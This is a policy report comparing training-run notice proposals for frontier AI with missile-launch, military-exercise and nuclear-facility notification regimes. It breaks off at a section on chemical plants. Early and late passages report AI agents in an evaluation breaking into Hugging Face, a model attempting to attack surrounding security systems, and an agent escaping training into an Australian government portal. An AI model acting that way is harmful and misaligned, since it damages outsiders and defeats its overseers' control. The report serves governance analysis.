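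Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, agents in a test posed a greater risk to outsiders than the released products did. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

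A training notice would probably not have protected Hugging Face. The company had no reason to think it would become a target, and the attack took place during an evaluation, which a notice about training might not have covered. Quick detection by OpenAI would have helped it more. The attack went on for days. Under the limits OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause such activity about an hour after the first suspicious signs. But if a notice had included the monitoring plan, an evaluator could have asked in June why OpenAI did not watch all its tests this closely.

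### Assessing risks when training starts

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he described the delay, Amodei proposes a federal law that would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model, and again when it starts to use the model internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. The law would apply earlier and more widely than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. That framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use in which a model might get around oversight.

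In the example run, the company would write its first assessment on day 1 and a second around day 90, when internal use began, both long before the release on day 150. Their usefulness to outsiders would depend on who received them and when. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. An agency can't block a run it doesn't know about, so his law would need some form of training notice to work. The law would also be much closer to an approval regime than Belfield's list is.

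He would add a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

OpenAI made a different proposal on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier RL run. Ideally, these documents would amount to "safety cases", organised arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, since each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

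According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The company would also track where it had used a model's output, such as in training data for other models, so that it could remove the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned.

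This proposal covers the RL stage, which Belfield's list omits and for which the EU requires no second notice. But all the reviewers work for the company. Even an excellent safety case might not help a cyber agency or a hospital unless OpenAI sent them the relevant parts.

### Three critics

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) supports mandatory assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks Amodei's plan would slow AI far too little. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods in the later run. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial"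 because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead without changing the overall pace of AI very much.

The waiting period does better in the group's model. If every improvement to an AI model had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first by two weeks and the second by four. All these figures are very uncertain.

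Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. If that failed, he would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the science of assessing AI risks is too immature for a government to judge each company's safety arguments without disputes. This is a serious problem for any rule that makes training depend on a safety case, but less so for a training notice, since an agency can prepare for a model without deciding whether it is safe enough.

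Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is more worried about the documents themselves. In his response to the essay, he says companies' risk reports have often been revealing and sometimes embarrassing for the companies. But he doubts that anyone could write a legal requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He supports independent audits but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. These objections apply equally to training notices. A company can fill in all eight of Belfield's items and still describe its expected capabilities so vaguely that the notice is useless.

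David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected from the opposite direction. In a 13 September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frightened them. He argued that they were the frontier and needed neither a waiver from competition law nor a new regulator. He suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their position. He also told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

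Sacks was right that a company can act alone. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, and Anthropic announced its own delay eleven weeks after his post. He was less persuasive in arguing that product liability should replace regulation. He thinks companies will be careful because they would face enormous liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU has already chosen strict product liability, with rules that start on 9 December. But liability pays victims after the harm, and product liability is hard to apply when the model that did the damage was not yet a product. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, which seems better for anyone who cares about early warning.

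### What keeps a voluntary announcement accurate

Outsiders have no direct way to confirm that Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, says that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. That is probably too strong if embedded evaluators were told of the plan, but neither they nor Anthropic has published anything to settle this. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin pretraining.

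The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose its risks, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains, and investors can sue over false statements. Even the Tech Trenches essay accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. The company listed its shares on 19 November, so it could also have faced legal consequences for a seriously misleading essay eleven days later. However, the law is more lenient about forecasts, such as a January start.

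A prospectus is also written for investors, who need to know that a delay might reduce revenue but have less use for the details that would help a cyber agency. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the document to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't otherwise slow down alone. If he is right, the delay is best understood as a security measure, and officials shouldn't count on another one.

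Companies don't always announce a change of plan. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". By November it had removed those words from its website, and a spokesperson called this a marketing decision, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) quotes. The model never came out under that name. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished it and used it to improve a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, some of Opus's ability may have reached the public through Sonnet while anyone preparing for Opus was waiting for its release.

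Commitments can change just as quietly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The change appeared in a marked-up document on its website but not in the main list of revisions. A developer that voluntarily gives notice should therefore also promise to correct it prominently, because an outdated date can mislead people as badly as a false one.

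Evaluators embedded in AI companies could check the companies' announcements, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, when the company was presumably deciding on the delay. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access that the companies promised. Sacks also questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

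Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic and depends on it for access. METR could still embarrass a company that announced a false date, if its contract let it publish what it knew.

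Anthropic could solve part of this problem with little effort. When it sets the planned dates and compute, it could publish a cryptographic hash of them, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents, as it already does for unpatched software flaws. It could publish the plan when it releases the model. Outsiders would then know whether the run had really moved from November to January. They would still need evidence from an evaluator or an electricity bill to confirm when it began.

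## Notice of missile launches and military exercises

Governments have exchanged notice of missile tests and military exercises since the Cold War, because a rival could mistake either for the start of an attack. The rival would have very little time to correct the mistake. A missile fired from a submarine near Norway or Greenland could hit Moscow in under 15 minutes, according to Bruce Blair, a nuclear expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995). Officers who know a test is due are less likely to mistake it for a first strike.

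### The 1988 agreement on missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* in Moscow on 31 May 1988. At least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, each country must tell the other the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one.

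The notices pass between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, one in Washington and one in Moscow, which the governments agreed to create in 1987 and which have their own translators and experts. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of such agreements, found no reports of disruption since 1988. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Most information about compliance is secret. But each country's warning systems would probably detect an unannounced launch by the other, so the absence of public complaints is fairly good evidence that both comply.

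The agreement's narrow scope helped it succeed. Negotiators had already drafted similar wording for START, a much larger arms treaty, and in mid-May 1988 the United States proposed signing that part separately, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The governments signed it about two weeks later, but didn't sign START until 1991. In 2000 they tried to set up a more ambitious centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened because the governments disagreed about missile defence, funding, liability and tax. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longest.

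In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it attacked the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The notice could reduce the risk that Washington would mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear war, but it was not meant to protect the people of Dnipro.

A similar 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. It doesn't cover cruise missiles, which fly low under their own power. In March 2022 India accidentally launched one, and it flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and did not acknowledge the accident until 48 hours later.

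### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in November 2002, extended launch notices to much of the world. Subscribing states promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, giving the general class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also file an annual declaration about their missile and space programmes. The promises are political, and NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)* notes that the code has no inspections or penalties.

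The Code began with 93 states and now has 145. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel are among those that have not joined. North Korea fired more than 25 ballistic missiles between January and late May 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026). Most subscribers have no long-range missiles to announce, so the membership figure overstates how many of the world's worrying launches the Code covers.

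In 2005 only about a third of subscribers filed their annual declarations. Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022) explain in *The HCoC at Twenty* that the share rose to more than two-thirds within a few years, partly because the Code introduced a simplified form. They call the rate among states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory", though they were writing for an EU-funded project that promotes the Code. Launch notices have been less consistent. Russia began sending them in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States sent none. The United States started in 2010. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so Alberque and colleagues say that outsiders can't assess whether either country complies today.

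The Code also sets no deadline, which became an issue in July 2026, when China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. The missile came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited in nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China had warned several countries, but the US State Department complained that it received only a few hours' notice and too few details. On 11 August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Foreign Ministry, 2026) argues that regular notices "do not constrain any nation's military development". China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and said that his country's earlier voluntary notices did not oblige it to send more. Voluntary announcements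 by AI companies likewise do not oblige them to make more.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It had four stages, weighed six tons and climbed to about 900 miles. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Seeing only one did not reassure them, because Russian planners thought an attack might begin with a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind their radars.

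Norway had warned Russia of the launch. Its Foreign Ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994, although a Norwegian military spokesman later gave the date as 14 December. The letter named the type of rocket and gave coordinates for where each stage would fall. Because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions, the letter gave a launch period of nearly four weeks, from 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their governments and added that no reply was necessary.

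Yury Fokin, a senior official in Russia's Foreign Ministry, said that his ministry relayed the notice to the Defence Ministry on both 28 and 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. Fokin had an obvious reason to blame someone else, but he gave exact dates and the Defence Ministry declined to comment. The Nuclear Museum claims that the message never reached Russian officials. That is hard to reconcile with Fokin's statement, or with the Los Angeles Times' report that Russian officials confirmed receiving notice.

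Most accounts agree that the warning did not reach the radar operators. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says its own commander knew about the launch and knew that the scientists had notified Russia. If Fokin was right, the notice crossed a border and passed between two ministries, then got lost between the Defence Ministry and its radar stations. The process therefore failed at the second step from notice to preparedness, because the warning did not reach someone able to act. More lead time would not have helped, since the Defence Ministry had first received the notice 28 days before the launch. If Norway had asked the radar command to confirm that it had received the warning, the lack of a reply might have revealed the problem before the launch.

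It is also possible that the operators, or their superiors, heard that a rocket was due but expected a small one. Scientists had launched 607 research rockets from the same site, and this was the largest. Norway gave the model and number of stages in its letter but did not mention that the rocket was unusually big. In that case the notice failed at the third step, understanding. An official could misunderstand a training notice in the same way if the company gave a figure in FLOP without mentioning that the run was ten times larger than its last one.

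Experts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects their accounts. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, used the briefcase that linked him to his nuclear commanders. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm reached the briefcase, but the alert level returned to normal within minutes and launch crews reportedly never heard of the alarm.

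Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He thinks officials may have staged the scene with the briefcase a day later, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Russia was then fighting badly in Chechnya, and its government had reason to remind the West of its nuclear weapons. Podvig also argues that Russia's system is not designed to respond to a single missile and would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. This makes the most alarming accounts hard to believe, though PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details. Even on Podvig's account, the notice failed in its purpose of preventing a false alarm.

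When Norway launched another research rocket in January 1999, Russia's missile forces detected it, confirmed that it was harmless and said so publicly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* attributes this to better communication between the foreign and defence ministries, and perhaps to better computers.

### The Vienna Document and large exercises

Troops massing near a border for training can look like an invasion force. The Vienna Document is a set of politically binding rules that addresses this problem. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, apply it to Europe and Central Asia. The first version dates from 1990 and the current one from 2011.

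A state must announce a large exercise at least 42 days in advance. It must also invite the other states to send observers if the exercise exceeds a second set of thresholds.

| Size of the exercise | Notice 42 days ahead | Observers invited |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Troops in a parachute or amphibious landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Reaching any one of the thresholds is enough. Each state must also accept up to three inspections of its territory a year, so other states can check for themselves.

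However, the rules make an exception for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. For these, the state gives notice only when the exercise begins, and it needn't invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. An army may legitimately want to test how quickly it can respond. But on 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in its western and central regions while its forces were seizing Crimea.

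A state can also stay just below a threshold. For Zapad 2017, a joint exercise in western Russia and Belarus, the two countries declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates were several times higher, partly because they included activities that Russia treated as separate exercises. Developers could similarly avoid a compute threshold by staying just below it or by treating parts of one training run as separate runs.

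Under the Vienna Document's strongest provision, a state worried by another state's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, whether or not the activity meets a threshold. The other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy the state that asked, it can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours.

Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022, when Russia had well over 100,000 troops near its borders. Russia did not answer. On 13 February Ukraine called for a meeting with Russia and the other OSCE states, which took place two days later without the Russians. Meanwhile, Russia and Belarus were holding a joint exercise that they said stayed within the Vienna Document's limits. They extended it on 20 February, the day it was due to end. On 24 February Russian troops invaded Ukraine, some of them crossing from Belarus.

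Russia's refusal to explain went on record, and other governments could treat it as one more sign of danger. But they already had satellite images and intelligence reports, and the procedure gave them no means of stopping the invasion. Notice between states works when both sides want to avoid an accidental war, but it can't reassure anyone about a government that has decided to attack.

### What outsiders could check about a training run

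Radars and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, and satellites can photograph troops gathered for an exercise. A state that breaks its promise to give notice therefore risks being caught even without inspectors. A developer that trains a model without giving notice is much less likely to be caught. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but heavy power use does not show that it is training a model, because running finished models for customers can also use a great deal of power.

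The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* assesses which claims about AI an outsider could confirm. The Board thinks outsiders can, or soon will be able to, verify how much computing power a developer uses and how it divides that power between training and running models. They could also verify where the chips are, where the training data came from and whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. Current methods can't reliably show what is happening inside a model.

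Under one proposal that the Board calls promising, a developer would notify its home government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check the notice before giving the developer access to the chips. This would work best for rented chips, because a developer that owns its data centre is its own supplier, so someone else would have to check the notice. The Board adds that the arrangement could support a licensing system. If suppliers had to withhold chips until a government was satisfied, the notice would already work much like an application for approval.

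Governments could also fit tamper-detecting meters to existing data centres to record power use and the traffic between chips. In the earlier example, the power readings could expose a developer that declared 30,000 chips and used 100,000. Together with the traffic records, they might also show roughly when training began. But these devices can't record what the chips are computing, so training a model to translate could look much like training one to hack.

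Inspectors could learn more with "confidential computing", a feature of recent chips. A developer and an evaluator would agree on a program and each supply a secret input, such as a model and a set of test questions. Each would learn the final score and nothing else about the other's input. The Board warns that this probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state. Rival governments would need stronger protection, perhaps from special hardware built into the chips or from a data centre they built and guarded together. Of the experts consulted on the hardware, the most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

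All these methods work better once training has started. Two months before a run, an inspector could confirm that the chips exist, but not what the developer will do with them. A missile notice also describes an intention, but the other side can normally compare it with the launch within days.

### Reassurance and preparation

A radar officer who receives a launch notice mainly has to avoid overreacting. The date, launch area and impact area are usually enough for that, and the officer needs no new budget or forecast. A hospital that hears about a coming AI model has to update its systems, and the most useful part of the notice is a prediction of what the model will be able to do, which the developer may get wrong. The success of the 1988 agreement is therefore good evidence that rivals can reliably exchange simple facts for decades, but much weaker evidence that people will prepare for a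 new capability if told about it.

States also have a reason to cooperate that developers lack, because each government that sends launch notices receives them in return and becomes safer. A developer gets nothing comparable from a hospital or a school, and exchanging plans with its competitors could violate competition law. However, a government can fine a company on its territory or demand its records, while no court can fine Russia for missing a notice under the Vienna Document. A legal duty is therefore more important for training notices than for launch notices, and easier to enforce once officials know a run has taken place.

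Governments might still want to exchange notices about AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board worries about an AI arms race and thinks trusted information could reduce tension. But American officials notify Russia of a missile test to make clear that the launch is harmless. If they notified China of an enormous training run, Chinese leaders might conclude that they were falling behind and speed up, as the race models predict when rivals are close and the race is decisive.

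The closest AI equivalent to the Norwegian rocket is probably an agent that escapes from training and enters another country's computers. A model has already done this, reaching the online portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese or Russian government network, officials could easily mistake the accident for an American cyberattack. Advance notice of the training run would help little, because the developer doesn't expect its agents to escape. In 1971, well before they agreed to announce all their long-range missile launches, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about accidental or unauthorised incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar promise about escaped AI agents would require the developer to tell its own government within hours, and that government to know whom to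 call.

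## When a nuclear facility must be declared

Nuclear inspectors need much more than the 24 hours' notice that governments give of missile launches, because they have to plan inspections and install equipment. Code 3.1, the rule on when governments must declare a new nuclear plant, has had two versions. One sets the deadline shortly before the plant receives nuclear material, and the other requires notice as soon as the government decides to build.

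Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country signs a safeguards agreement that sets out the general principles. The technical details, including Code 3.1, are in "subsidiary arrangements" that the government and the agency agree on.

### From 180 days to the decision to build

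The 1976 version of the code required a government to send design information, normally on a standard questionnaire, at least 180 days before a facility was due to receive nuclear material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history of how governments strengthened the inspection system, reports that in practice the information could arrive as little as 30 days before. The deadline had some logic, because a plant with no uranium or plutonium can't produce material for a bomb, and 180 days seemed long enough to check the design and plan inspections.

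Iraq showed that a country could nearly finish building nuclear facilities in secret without breaking this rule. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had missed for years. Two plants, Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya, were already using nuclear material. Three other large sites, Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, were at an advanced stage of construction but had not yet received any. Iraq had no firm obligation to declare those three until 180 days before the material arrived.

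If the duty to declare a plant begins with the decision to build it, an undeclared building site is evidence of a violation. Under the old code, a half-built plant that nobody had declared could be legal. The earlier deadline would probably not have made Iraq disclose its work. Iraq had hidden some of that work in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and it could have ignored a stricter rule too.

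IAEA staff proposed the change in November 1991, and several governments objected. Germany, supported by Cuba, Canada and Egypt, said it would be hard to tell which information was relevant so early in a project. India and Zaire thought early design information was too trivial and expensive to collect. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies sometimes helped with designs and would have to consent to sharing them. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested sending the information in stages, and the version that the IAEA's board approved in February 1992 works that way:

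| Stage | What the government sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | The plant's purpose, planned capacity and location | As soon as the government decides |
| Preliminary design | More detail, such as the layout of important equipment | As the design develops |
| Before construction | A full questionnaire based on preliminary plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
| Before operation | A second questionnaire on the plant as built | At least 180 days before nuclear material arrives |

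Tim Eggar, a British minister, told Parliament that much of the design information that a similar European proposal would require might not exist nine months before construction, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 31 March 1993 vol 222 c208W* (1993). The staged approach partly solves this problem, since the first message needs to include only a few basic facts.

The board could not impose the new version, so each country had to agree to amend its own arrangements. By September 2009, every country with significant nuclear activities but no nuclear weapons had done so, according to *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009).

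### What inspectors do with the extra time

Inspectors can ask for changes while a plant is still being designed, when changes are easiest. They can install their equipment during construction, develop new inspection methods if the plant needs them, and budget for the work. They can also check things that become hard to check later, such as the path of a pipe before builders cover it with concrete.

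The IAEA receives the notice and does most of this preparation, so the notice doesn't have to pass through several offices, as notice of an AI model might. Outside evaluators of AI models are in a position more like the inspectors'. With early notice, they could ask the developer to save copies of the model at useful points in training, and agree on the access they will need.

### Iran and the Fordow plant

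Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after outsiders discovered that it was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Such plants raise the proportion of the type of uranium used in reactors and bombs. Iran and the IAEA made the change by exchanging letters, as is usual. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 180-day rule. Washington Examiner (2023) describes this as a response to UN sanctions.

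On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Construction had begun in 2006, and Western intelligence services had found the site before Iran disclosed it, according to the Wikipedia article *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant*. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal".

He would have been right under the 1976 version, as long as no nuclear material was due to arrive before 20 March 2010. Iran was about three years late under the modified version. The dispute was therefore about whether Iran could suspend the modified version.

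Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that, under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, neither side could alter the subsidiary arrangements alone, and that the agreement had no procedure for suspending them. Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, adds that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either. Iran had also amended them several times without asking parliament, such as when it expanded Natanz. By Iran's reasoning, the 180-day rule would not have bound Iran either.

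Some people thought the modified code was part of the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement giving inspectors wider access. Iran accepted the code at about the same time as it said it would apply the protocol provisionally, which may explain the confusion. Acton points out that countries without an Additional Protocol had also accepted the modified code.

The United States claimed that Iran had started building Fordow before March 2007. If so, Iran had broken the modified code even if the suspension was valid. The head of the IAEA confirmed on 30 September 2009 that Iran had violated its obligations. The legal case against Iran is much stronger than Iran's defence, but the code did not get the IAEA an early warning. It mainly let the agency call the secret construction a breach without having to establish when uranium would arrive.

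### Iran's position since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran announced a third enrichment site and declared a plant at Isfahan to the agency. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports that Iran had already begun equipping the new site. If that site was the Isfahan plant, Iran must have decided to build it before declaring it, so the notice was probably late under the modified code.

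Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Although location is among the first facts that the modified code requires, a government can give notice of a plant and still leave inspectors unable to find it.

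Iran does not appear to have resumed applying the modified code. In a statement to the IAEA's board after UN sanctions returned in September 2025, the European Union called on Iran to implement the code fully and repeated that Iran could not suspend it on its own, according to EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

Iran's objections now go far beyond Code 3.1. On 2 July 2025 it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By September, IAEA (2025) reported that it had received no updated design questionnaires since 13 June. In February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By then Iran had allowed inspectors into each of its undamaged facilities at least once, except a power plant under construction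 at Karun, the kind of unfinished site that inspectors are supposed to be able to examine early.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month. In September and October 2026, inspectors worked only at the Bushehr power plant, according to a version of the agency's November report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published. Iran said in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This argument covers safeguards in general, so it would excuse Iran from the old version of the code as well as the new one. The IAEA maintains that nothing allows a country to suspend its safeguards agreement.

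### When the duty should begin for a training run

A developer that gives notice when it decides to train a model is like a government that declares a nuclear plant when it decides to build it. Giving notice shortly before release, which is closer to American policy since 2026, is like declaring the plant shortly before nuclear material arrives.

However, notice before a model's release comes at a more dangerous point than notice did under the old nuclear code. A plant without nuclear material can't make fuel for a bomb, but a model awaiting release already works. Thieves can steal it, and it can attack other companies, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The arrival of uranium at a plant is more like the point in training when a model first becomes capable of serious harm, which its developer may not recognise at the time.

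Lawmakers also shouldn't copy the 180-day figure, because a deadline that was too late for nuclear plants would be early for an AI model. The developer in the example run releases its model 150 days after pretraining begins, so a notice 180 days before release would arrive a month before the run. If a plant takes six years to build, 180 days is the last 8 per cent of the project. The last 8 per cent of the example run is 12 days, not much longer than the 8 days that the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.5.

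If the duty starts at the "decision", someone has to prove when the developer made it. A decision to build a reactor usually leaves a trail of budgets, contracts and permits. A decision to train a model may be a conversation between a few managers, who can later claim that they were still considering it. The EU's phrase "becomes known" raises the same difficulty. The modified nuclear code limits the problem by also setting a deadline tied to the start of construction, which is easier to date.

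A training rule could likewise require notice once a developer reserves chips for a particular run, and no later than the first day of pretraining. In the example, notice on that day would still come 150 days before release. A stricter rule could require notice 30 days before the run, but a developer that decided late might then have to leave its chips idle, at a cost of about $144 million. It could use them for other work, but it would still have to delay the run. The first day of pretraining is easier to defend as a deadline, although it gives evaluators less time to prepare.

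### When the plan changes

A reactor stays in one place for decades, but a developer can enlarge a training run, move part of it to another data centre or add months of reinforcement learning after sending the notice. The modified code requires notice when a government decides to modify an existing nuclear facility.

The IAEA later complained that Iran had substantially changed the set-up for producing highly enriched uranium at its Fordow plant without telling the agency in advance, according to Crisis Group. The agency said this undermined its ability to adjust its inspections, and it began inspecting the plant more often and more intensively. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the report incorrect.

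A similar duty for AI would have to specify which changes require a new notice, because developers adjust their training runs constantly. Examples could include a rise of a third in the expected computation or the addition of a long period of training on hacking tasks. This duty would fill a gap in the EU's rules, which require only one notice for each model. It would also require officials who could read the updates and change their own plans in response.

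Sending information in stages would suit training runs well. A developer could give the dates and approximate amount of computation when it reserves the chips, a capability forecast when pretraining begins, and test results as they arrive. Before release, it would describe the finished model, much as a government describes a plant as built. Germany's 1991 objection would apply even more strongly to the first stage, because a developer may not know before training whether its model will be able to hack into a bank's computers, whereas engineers know a plant's planned capacity before construction starts.

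### The right to check

Inspectors have the right to verify a plant's design throughout its life and after it closes. Most recipients of a training notice would have no such right. The European Commission is a partial exception because it can now demand information and test models. A national cyber agency or an independent evaluator would usually need the developer's permission to do either.

A legal right to access doesn't guarantee it, as Iran has shown since June 2025, but it means that a refusal has consequences. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA told governments in November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. Two months earlier, the IAEA's board had asked for the matter to go to the UN Security Council, according to Tabnak. By contrast, an AI developer that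 turns away an evaluator may break no rule, and the public may never hear about it.

When the duty to give notice begins also affects what officials can do about a secret training run. If developers only have to give notice before release, an employee who reveals an undeclared run may not have revealed anything illegal. If they have to give notice before training, the undeclared run is itself a violation, and officials can act without first proving that the model is dangerous. They would still have to discover the run, and satellite images, which helped expose Natanz, would be much less useful for detecting one.

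## Chemical plants and local emergency planning

Since 1986, American law has required chemical plants to tell local officials which dangerous substances they hold, and required those officials to plan for an accident. Firefighters, hospital staff, head teachers and neighbours all need to be ready for a fire at a chemical plant, and few of them know much about chemicals. By contrast, when the IAEA receives notice of a new nuclear plant, it does most of the preparation itself. Of the older notice systems, the chemical one comes closest to aiming at shared preparedness.

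### The law that followed Bhopal

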